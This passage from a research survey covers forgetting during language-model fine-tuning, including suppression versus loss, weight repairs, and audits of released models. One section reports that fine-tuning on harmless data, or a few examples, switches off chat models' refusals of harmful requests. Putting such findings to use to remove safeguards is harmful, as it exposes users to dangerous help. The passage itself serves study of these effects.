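### Rules that a model can read but no longer writes

The grammar experiments in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* show when suppression turns into loss. Each sequence in the main experiment starts as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, until four rounds have produced 16 tokens. Every symbol has six possible replacement pairs, and no two symbols share a pair, so each valid sequence has exactly one derivation. There are about 11 trillion valid sequences,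 far too many for a model with 12.6 million weights to memorise.

For fine-tuning, the researchers removed three of the six replacements for every symbol. They then tracked three things:

- *Use in output.* They had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a removed rule.
- *Internal representation.* They swapped a permitted pair in the input for a removed pair with the same meaning, and measured whether the model's internal activity stayed the same.
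- *Use in prediction.* They gave the model text containing removed rules and measured how well it predicted a permitted continuation.

The model soon stopped writing the removed rules, but for a long time afterwards its activity hardly changed when a removed pair replaced a permitted one, and its predictions from such text stayed close to the best possible. These predictions show that the model was still using the information. A probe alone could not show this, because it can find information that the model no longer uses.

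The outputs change after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the representations decay after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore makes the outputs take twice as long to change and the representations four times as long to decay. The table gives an example for a hypothetical model.

| Learning rate | Steps until the outputs change | Steps until the representations decay |
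|---|---|---|
| η | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| η/2 | 2,000 | 400,000 |

The outputs change when the model is 1% of the way to the decay of its representations at the original learning rate, and only 0.5% of the way at half that rate. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that lower learning rates do less damage at the same training loss.

One experiment tested whether the slow decay came from noise in the updates or from continued suppression. The loss was changed so that it stopped lowering the probability of any token already about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. Use of the removed rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed at the same rate as before.

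Weight decay could also degrade the representations sooner, but this takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. At Chatterjee and colleagues' most common settings, that is 500,000 steps, so weight decay should matter little in ordinary fine-tuning.

### The bilingual check

To see whether natural language behaves the same way, the researchers pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. To test how well the model still represented French, they compared its activations on a French sentence with those on the same sentence with most of the words shuffled. If the two are similar, the model no longer encodes the sentence's meaning.

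The representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps, when the model had already almost stopped writing French. Consistent with this, a model retrained on bilingual text from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. An English-Turkish pair showed a similar gap between the decline in output and the decline in representations.

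The gap between suppression and loss was much shorter here than in the grammar, where it spanned several orders of magnitude. One thousand steps is about 33 million tokens, less than half of one pass through the code instructions that Biderman and colleagues used. An ordinary amount of fine-tuning can therefore cause real loss, at least in a model this small and at this learning rate (0.00006). The researchers also trained released coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use a single formatting style, and there the timescales of suppression and loss separated only in some cases.

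### Editing the fine-tuned weights

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a fine-tuned model without retraining it. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split each matrix of differences into parts using singular value decomposition, and add only the parts with the largest singular values back to the original weights. For a square matrix, a part's singular value must be at least about 2.9 times the median for the part to be kept. In one layer of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 parts were kept.

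They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and ran nine other tests on each fine-tuned model. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least 3 points. The repair recovered 81% of this damage on average and kept 97% of the score on the new task, but it failed in some cases, as these examples show.

| Model and new task | Other test | Original, % | Fine-tuned, % | Repaired, % |
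|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical exams | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, medical exams | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2 | 26.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama, yes/no reasoning | GSM8K | 72.2 | 55.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen, choosing answer sentences | MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 84.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, whether one sentence implies another | ARC (science questions) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 |

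The repair also lowered Qwen's score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts. The score had stayed within 3 points of the original 47.7% after training on logic questions, but it fell to 28.9% after the repair.

The recovery of GSM8K accuracy from 1.1% to 81.6% doesn't show that the ability was suppressed rather than lost, because the repair starts from the original weights. Restoring those weights would bring back every old ability, even one that fine-tuning had completely erased. The experiment does show that the model could have learned the medical questions without most of the damage, since the repaired model did as well on them as the fine-tuned one.

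Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, a simpler edit that halves every part of the change in weights equally, reversed 76% of the damage. This casts some doubt on Abro and Tahir's belief that the weak parts they discard are noise left over from training, and that this noise causes most of the damage. The result is close to the 75% that the quadratic formula predicts, although the formula is about loss and the match may be a coincidence.

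The two edits were also compared on Qwen trained on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, with the remaining change scaled to the same overall size. Averaging brought GSM8K back to 91.1% and ARC to 81.7%, while the spectral repair brought them to 90.3% and 75.3%. But the spectral repair kept nearly all of an incidental gain on HellaSwag, and averaging lost most of it. The spectral repair's advantage seems to be that it preserves what the model gained. The parts of the change it discards may be no more harmful than the parts it keeps.

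### Correcting only the output

A much more limited repair leaves the weights alone and adjusts the final probabilities. If fine-tuning had merely made a model too fond of certain words or too confident, the same correction in every context could undo the damage. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this by replacing each token's logit z(v) with

z(v)/T + b(v)

where b(v) is a fixed bonus or penalty for the token and a temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident. The tests covered 14 pairs of original and further-trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and measured how well each predicted web text. Because such a correction can improve any model, Yang fitted one to the original model too and counted only the extra benefit to the further-trained one.

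The bonuses alone recovered less than 10% of the lost prediction accuracy in every pair. Adding the temperature raised the best result to 36%, for an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model. For two Qwen models given further pretraining on mathematics, which had the largest losses, the combined correction recovered only about 1%.

Recovering 36% doesn't show that this part was suppressed or that the rest was lost. In a small simulation, Yang damaged a model by adding random noise to its output weights, and the same kind of correction recovered 29%. A damaged model is wrong more often, so lowering its confidence will probably help whatever the cause. The unrecovered part could still be suppressed, because a fixed correction can't repair suppression that depends on the context. If the router company's model now produces "gateway" too often in woodworking answers, a penalty on that word would also spoil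 its help-desk replies.

### When recovery fails

In several of these studies, a recovery test failed even though another test showed that the information was still there. In the grammar experiment, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with removed rules, to complete. It used almost entirely permitted rules, but at that stage it could still interpret the removed ones, so prompting alone would have suggested that it had lost them.

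Adding worked examples to the prompt can lower a fine-tuned model's score further. After Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, and from 58.9 to 24.2, about chance level, with five. For InstructGPT, by contrast, a few examples recovered the entire loss on the DROP reading test. Whether examples help seems to depend on how fine-tuning has affected the model's ability to learn from them.

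Zheng and colleagues also tried to restore the old facts about their invented people by subtracting some of the weight changes made while the model learned new ones. After a long search over settings, the best result was 22.6% accuracy on the old questions, with accuracy on the new ones above 99%, although retraining had shown that the model still held nearly all of the old facts.

Even the speed of relearning, the "savings" measure from the early network studies, is ambiguous. In the grammar model, the removed rules took longer to relearn after longer fine-tuning, and this slowdown began while a probe could still read them almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had kept lowering the rules' probability, and retraining had to reverse that first. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

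A failed test is evidence only that the ability can't be recovered by that method. The evidence for real loss is stronger when several tests agree. After 1,000 steps, for example, the bilingual model's representations of French had deteriorated, and relearning French took nearly as long as learning it the first time.

### Lost scores and unwanted behaviour

Whether the model's French is lost or only suppressed makes no difference to the router company's customers, but it matters to the company because suppression may be much easier to fix. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, training on some of the old questions also restored answers to the others. If the model stops answering Python questions, training it on some general Python examples may restore far more Python ability than those examples cover. The company should also check the format of the answers and try a few other prompts before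 concluding that an ability is lost.

The same evidence is discouraging for developers who want fine-tuning to remove a behaviour, such as a willingness to help with dangerous requests. The behaviour can disappear from the outputs long before the representations behind it decay, and a little further training may bring it back. Zheng and colleagues found that a chat model's safety behaviour was just as easy to switch off and back on, with a handful of examples for each change.

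Longer training would eventually degrade the representations, but if random noise causes this, it should also degrade useful abilities that the training data don't exercise. To show that a behaviour is gone, a developer would need to try hard to bring it back by retraining and editing the model as well as prompting it.

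## Before-and-after audits of released models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fine-tuned the models themselves, often on one narrow dataset. Developers of released models usually train on much broader data and in several stages. Researchers can audit how a stage affects a model's abilities by giving the same questions to the published versions from before and after it and comparing the answers.

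Audits show what happens in practice, but they usually can't isolate the effect of SFT. A released chat model has typically gone through SFT and then reinforcement learning or training on preferences, and its developers may have averaged several sets of weights. Any of these steps could have caused the forgetting, and a later step may have reversed forgetting caused by an earlier one.

### Nearly 30 comparisons

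Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which cover almost 100 subjects. The table shows some of their overall results. Both columns are percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Training stage | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
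| | Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
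| | s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, more data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, and the models gained slightly more correct answers than they lost. Larger Qwen2.5 models forgot less, especially as a share of their earlier correct answers. By the corrected estimate, that share was 17% for the 3-billion-weight model and 9% for the 32-billion-weight model. Luo and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they trained every size with the same recipe. Size made no consistent difference in further pretraining on code, where forgetting was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest.

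Forgetting from instruction tuning was highest in culture and knowledge. In culture, it was 12% to 17% for the Qwen2.5 models and 25% for Llama. In mathematics, these models gained 16% to 19% and lost only 4% to 8%.

The category names are somewhat misleading. "Culture" has only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects. Most questions on history, law and medicine are in the liberal arts and science categories, where the same models forgot only 4% to 9%.

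The prompts also differed, with worked examples for the base models but not for the instruction-tuned ones. These examples may have helped the base models with the unusual culture tasks, which would exaggerate the forgetting there. In mathematics, the prompts probably favored the tuned models, so some of the gain may come from the prompt. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, on which the base models had to answer without reasoning first, while the tuned models could work through each problem.

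Random variation adds to both the loss and gain columns, because the models sampled their answers and could answer differently on a second attempt. Harmon and colleagues think training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. The variation is therefore probably small for strong models, but weaker models may be less consistent.

### Reasoning models and narrow specialists

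Two of the models in the table bear on the dispute about SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by SFT on answers from its R1 model, while QwQ-32B's developers used reinforcement learning. Both models started from the same base model, and their forgetting was nearly equal, at 6.0% and 5.4% respectively. Harmon and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other models and didn't separate the two methods in their analysis.

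*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluates more than 20 open reasoning models and reaches a different conclusion. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally did well outside mathematics, while those trained with SFT often lost general capabilities. The SFT models improved on some other reasoning tasks but showed little benefit on tasks that don't need reasoning. Harmon and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and asked the models to reason before answering, so their tests may have missed some of these losses. The released models also differ in their data and settings, so neither audit can settle the dispute.

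Some narrow specialists forgot far more than the models in the table. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-weight model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of all answers, more than half of those its starting model got right. Even in mathematics it lost 17.1% and gained only 6.9%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have erased that much mathematical knowledge, so the model probably had trouble with the test format. Harmon and colleagues list it among the models trained from chat models, but its starting scores are identical to those of the Llama 3.1 base model. If it did start from the base model, the difference in prompts affects this comparison too.

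OpenThinker3-7B and Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B have the same starting scores, but the Nemotron model forgot twice as much. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a broad mixture of training data protects against forgetting better than code alone. That is plausible, but some of the Nemotron model's apparent forgetting comes from answers it put inside Python programs.

### Changes that knowledge tests miss

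A model can keep its factual knowledge and still become less useful. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combine 28 benchmarks into a test suite with three parts:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including how much it writes and which requests it refuses.
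- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, uses tools and keeps track of a conversation.

The researchers did the training themselves, so this is not a pure audit, but they started from seven released chat models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. They trained these models on mixtures of general data and legal or medical data. They describe the mixtures as realistic for industry, so the experiment is close to what a company might do.

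The SFT runs used 60,000 examples, half of them general, for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000001. Other runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers more strongly than the starting model does. With the amount of data, domain mix, learning rate and batch size matched, scores fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. In limited tests of GRPO, using three models and a reward model for legal answers, scores fell by about 4%.

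The table shows some of the changes after SFT on the legal mixture, each as a percentage of the starting model's score. A 4-point fall therefore counts as 20% from a starting score of 20, but only 5% from a starting score of 80.

| Measure | Llama, % | Gemma, % | Qwen, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Covering the key points of an answer | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
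| Amount written | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Model family mattered more than size, which had no consistent effect. The most serious losses were in languages other than English, where Llama's scores fell by as much as 29.4%. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion weights improved slightly on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

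The average of 12.7% probably overstates the loss of ability, because it includes changes in style. If the training answers were short and plain, a model that writes that way has learned what it was trained to do. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be desirable. The multilingual losses are harder to justify, and they occurred at a learning rate as low as the one that worked well for Lin and colleagues.

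SFT also brought only small gains on LegalBench, the main legal test. Scores rose by an average of 2.3% across the seven models, compared with 4.3% after DPO, which used a separate, larger dataset. Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of the losses. For Llama, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and coverage of key points ended 4.8% above its starting level.

Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3. Forgetting fell for some abilities and rose for others, so legal data alone can't explain the forgetting. Removing the general half of the mixture also had mixed effects, although this is only one of several trials of replay. Lower LoRA ranks reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less.

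### Merging the old and new weights

Developers can also try to recover old abilities by merging, which in its simplest form takes a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after training. Harmon and colleagues found that this didn't reliably help, though it worked modestly for OpenThinker-7B. A merge that gave the starting model 80% of the weight had a corrected MMLU score of 67.3%, compared with 66.1% for the starting model and 60.0% for OpenThinker-7B.

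Merging OpenThinker3-7B with its starting model failed badly. Each model alone answered roughly two thirds of the questions correctly, but a merge with 80% of the starting weights answered only 31.7% correctly, and one with 20% answered 24.9%. The merged models often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer.

In Abro and Tahir's experiments, simple averaging undid 76% of the damage, about as much as the quadratic formula predicts. But the formula doesn't fit OpenThinker3, because the merged models did worse than both the starting model and the trained one. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart.

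Thede and colleagues merged Llama-3.1-8B with its law-trained version using several methods. None failed in this way, but with all of them, keeping a larger share of the starting weights preserved more general ability and lost more of the legal improvement. They didn't compare merging with full fine-tuning at lower learning rates, so it's unclear whether merging is any better.

### An assistant trained on company documents

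Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a case much like the router company's. The developers wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents and still followed instructions. They started from Qwen3-8B, a released chat model, and trained it on the documents, alone or mixed with general chat data. They made the chat data by having Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tülu 3.

| Model | Questions about the company, % correct | IFEval, % |
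|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| After the mixed training and a repair stage | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone nearly halved the instruction-following score. Mixing in 30% chat data prevented most of this drop, but no mixture preserved the original score. Training with LoRA didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less about the company.

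The repair stage worked much like SDFT. The student was the trained model, and the data were general chat prompts. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, with fixed weights and no example answers in its prompt. The remaining 2-point gap from the original model on IFEval could easily be chance, because the benchmark has 541 prompts.

The score on company questions also rose by 5 points, although the repair data contained no company documents and the teacher model had little information about the company. If the gain is real, the student must already have stored some of these facts but been unable to use them in its answers. This resembles the suppressed knowledge in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. But the developers report only these two tests, so other abilities may have recovered less.

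Even SFT on a model's own unaltered answers lowered its IFEval score. In a separate test, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on answers it had just written, so the gradient should average zero. Their explanation is that each batch is a small random sample, so its gradient isn't exactly zero, and the model gradually drifts from the one that wrote the answers. An optimiser such as AdamW could make this worse, because it can turn a tiny random gradient into a sizeable step.

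Thinking Machines say that any practical learning rate causes this decline, but the results they show use a rate chosen for performance in the company experiment, not for retention. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that gentler settings might have kept more of the original score.

### Why released models seem to forget less

The audits generally find less forgetting than laboratory experiments such as Luo and colleagues', in which several models ended up scoring no better than guessing. One likely reason is that released models are fine-tuned on broader data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes an SFT mixture of 9 million samples covering chat, science, mathematics, code and two kinds of agent work. The mixture contains 44.5 billion tokens, about 600 times as many as in the code instructions Biderman and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on it continues to train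 most of the skills that standard benchmarks test.

The comparison of OpenThinker3 with the code model supports this explanation, but the Tülu 3 experiment in *CapTrack* doesn't. The two results may be compatible, since 60,000 general examples cover far less than 9 million. Developers of general-purpose models also have good reason to test many settings against a wide range of abilities, while Luo and colleagues used a single learning rate.

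Later stages of training can also hide what SFT did. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives scores for an open model after each stage:

| Stage | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | AIME26 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 50.4 | 66.8 | 47 |
| After SFT | 50.7 | 73.2 | 53 |
| After a further stage, APO | 57.3 | 75.5 | 70 |

SFT lowered none of the three scores here. But if the MMLU-Pro score had dropped to 45 after SFT and then recovered to 57.3, an audit of only the first and last versions would have shown the same improvement. Some developers now include a training stage much like the one that repaired the company assistant. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own outputs with guidance from more than ten specialised teacher models, and that the smaller Qwen3 models were trained in a similar way, with a larger model as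 the teacher.

Selection probably also affects these results. Developers are likely to fix or discard a general-purpose model that has lost much of its ability, so auditors never see the worst runs. Developers also choose which scores to publish. For each stage, the main results table in *Rufus-Air* gives the change on the benchmarks that the stage was meant to improve, where forgetting is least likely to appear. Specialist models such as OpenMath2 may show more forgetting partly because their developers had less reason to reject a model that was weak outside its subject.

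Auditors could separate some of these explanations if more developers published their intermediate versions. OLMo 3's developers have released versions saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions for factual reliability and found that the later stages improved it. Running a broader suite such as *CapTrack* on the same versions, and on the model from just before SFT, would show how much SFT damaged the model's capabilities and how much the later stages restored them.

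## Effects on refusals, factual reliability and the variety of answers

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to users without lowering its benchmark scores. The model may help with a dangerous request it used to refuse, or state a false birthplace more confidently than before. Some of these changes occur because the training data lack examples of an earlier behavior, and others because the model learns something its developers didn't intend.

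### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The researchers trained two chat models for one epoch on general instruction datasets, sent them harmful requests, and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

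| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before, % | Harmful replies after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002. A higher rate and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra epochs didn't always increase it.

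Later work suggests that better settings can avoid much of this. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate, batch size and number of updates for Llama models, which cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% with no loss of usefulness. They counted unsafe replies by keyword search, which is cruder than reading the replies.

Developers may miss these settings if they measure only performance on the new task. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on seven harmless tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally gave better task accuracy, but it also weakened refusals more in all three models. Even the lower rate substantially weakened refusals in Mistral-7B, which had already complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests on one test before this training.

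Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of these requests, while their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples and examples whose gradients conflicted little with the safety training did about as much damage as those with strong conflict. This counts against an earlier explanation that the damage comes from a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients.

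Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads it to refuse. They converted the activations after each layer into scores for the next token. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusing still rose through the layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and finished higher. *DataShield* (2026) likewise found that harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate in a fine-tuned model's activations, although the model had become more likely to comply.

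The evidence on where this happens is less clear. In the last layer, Guo and colleagues' measure of sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science answers. But they calculate sharpness from squared gradients of the refusal's log-probability, which tend to grow whenever a refusal becomes less likely. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the squared gradient on its logit grows ninefold. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. That wouldn't explain why the same measure fell in the middle layers, so the last layers may still have a special role.

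*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how harmless data reach the weights behind refusals. Suppose the first updates don't move the weights in a direction that matters for refusals, but the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends their path towards it. With a constant acceleration a, the weights move at²/2 in that direction after time t. If the refusal loss has curvature h there, it rises by

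½h(at²/2)² = ha²t⁴/8

Doubling the length of training then multiplies the damage by 16. Growth this fast can't last long, which may be why extra epochs didn't always matter in the 2023 experiments.

Refusals are also easy to restore, which suggests fine-tuning mostly suppresses them rather than erasing them. Guo and colleagues brought them back with a few safety examples. Starting the model's reply with the opening words of a refusal also halved compliance, without any training. This is weaker evidence, because a model will usually continue a refusal it has begun.

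Other behaviours learned late in training are also easily lost. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compares how much each skill improved in post-training (the stages after pretraining) with how much it fell in later fine-tuning. Skills that had improved more tended to fall more, with a correlation of about 0.9. Instruction following dropped by 8 to 15 points, while general knowledge barely changed. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because both quantities are calculated from the score after post-training, and a score that was high by chance would inflate both.

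The target answers also seem to affect how readily a model complies with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models with LoRA, using five random seeds for each dataset. Every run increased compliance with harmful requests. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. The paper describes its starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the raw pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

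The results also varied between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, models trained with the same recipe complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests.

### Stating facts the model doesn't know

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the target answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. Suppose a question asks which of four counties a village is in. The model doesn't know, so it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.6 and each county 0.1. The target is always a county, so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Every such question lowers the logit for "I don't know", while the target varies among the counties. If the model learns to give each county 0.25 and never to say that it doesn't know, the loss falls to 1.39, even though the model still can't tell which county a village is in.

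Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning data contain facts the model lacks. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size.

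The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all. At that point, a model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions whose answers it had reliably known before fine-tuning, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on facts it already knew well.

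Across all the runs, test accuracy fell in proportion to the share of unknown facts learned. For a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the fitted line predicts that learning the unknown half lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. The effect also appeared on other kinds of questions, but it was less than half as strong.

Gekhman and colleagues then changed the target for every unknown fact in this training set to "I don't know". The table shows the results as shares of all test questions, calculated from the paper's figures.

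| Target for unknown facts | Training | Right, % | Wrong, % | "I don't know", % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The objective was the same in all four rows. Changing the targets removed more than half of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones.

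In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When the training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on known facts outside it rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training set had only known facts, this accuracy ended at 95.8%. In a more realistic test on 15,000 Alpaca examples, standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy much less, from 82.0% to 79.5%.

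The loss could come from a habit of guessing or from limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. To compare these explanations, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. Before training, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind.

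| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers. Running out of storage space can't easily explain the difference, because the model learned all the facts in both cases. It is harder to rule out that the model learned a habit of guessing, since it might learn to guess only about things with unusual identifiers.

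The pattern fits the earlier formula, in which one example affects another in proportion to their overlap. In Kaplan and colleagues' version of the formula, the risk of forgetting a fact depends on the sum of its squared overlaps with all the new facts. Halving each overlap therefore has the same effect as learning a quarter as many new facts.

This damage depends heavily on the data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces hallucination, which suggests that some of the damage is easy to reverse. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying old facts while a model learned about new people only partly protected the old facts. Zheng and colleagues used invented biographies to show that a model can keep such facts and still fail to state them, so a wrong answer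 here doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the fact.

### Variety, confidence and examples in the prompt

SFT can narrow the variety of a model's answers because most prompts in a dataset come with a single answer. With enough data, the model should learn the full distribution of answers and avoid this narrowing, but limited data leave out some rare answers. For example, a reply that the router company's staff give once in 3,200 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 3,200 transcripts.

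Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that SFT narrowed the range of several models' outputs. They attributed this to the neglect of rare patterns in the data and the forgetting of earlier knowledge.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev and Fithian, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two sampled answers match. If staff write "gateway" 60% of the time and "router" 40%, this probability is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model that always writes "gateway" scores 1 and has too little variety, while one that picks equally among five words scores 0.2 and has too much. The paper found too little variety in some cases and too much in others, depending on the model and dataset. In every experiment, more training data brought the model's variety closer to that of the data.

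Training on more answers won't keep a model's output varied if those answers are uniform. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at the published stages of Olmo 3, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. SFT on reasoning written by two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's variety in meaning. The developers then used SFT again to train that model on answers from a wider range of sources. Variety rose, but was still 38% below the pretrained model's.

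The later stages removed much of the variety that the second dataset had restored, leaving 34%. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%. Turning off the written reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so the answer format was not the only cause of the narrowing.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in variety remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Stories lost 63% of their variety, yet a judging model rated them above the pretrained model's stories more than 97% of the time. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found much less variety in the stories of instruction-tuned models, with larger models generally showing less. Asking for several different stories at once did not close the gap.

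Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Once a model has learned its training answers, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. But if the model answers 80% of new two-option questions correctly, raising its confidence on them from 0.8 to 0.99 increases its average loss from 0.50 to 0.93.

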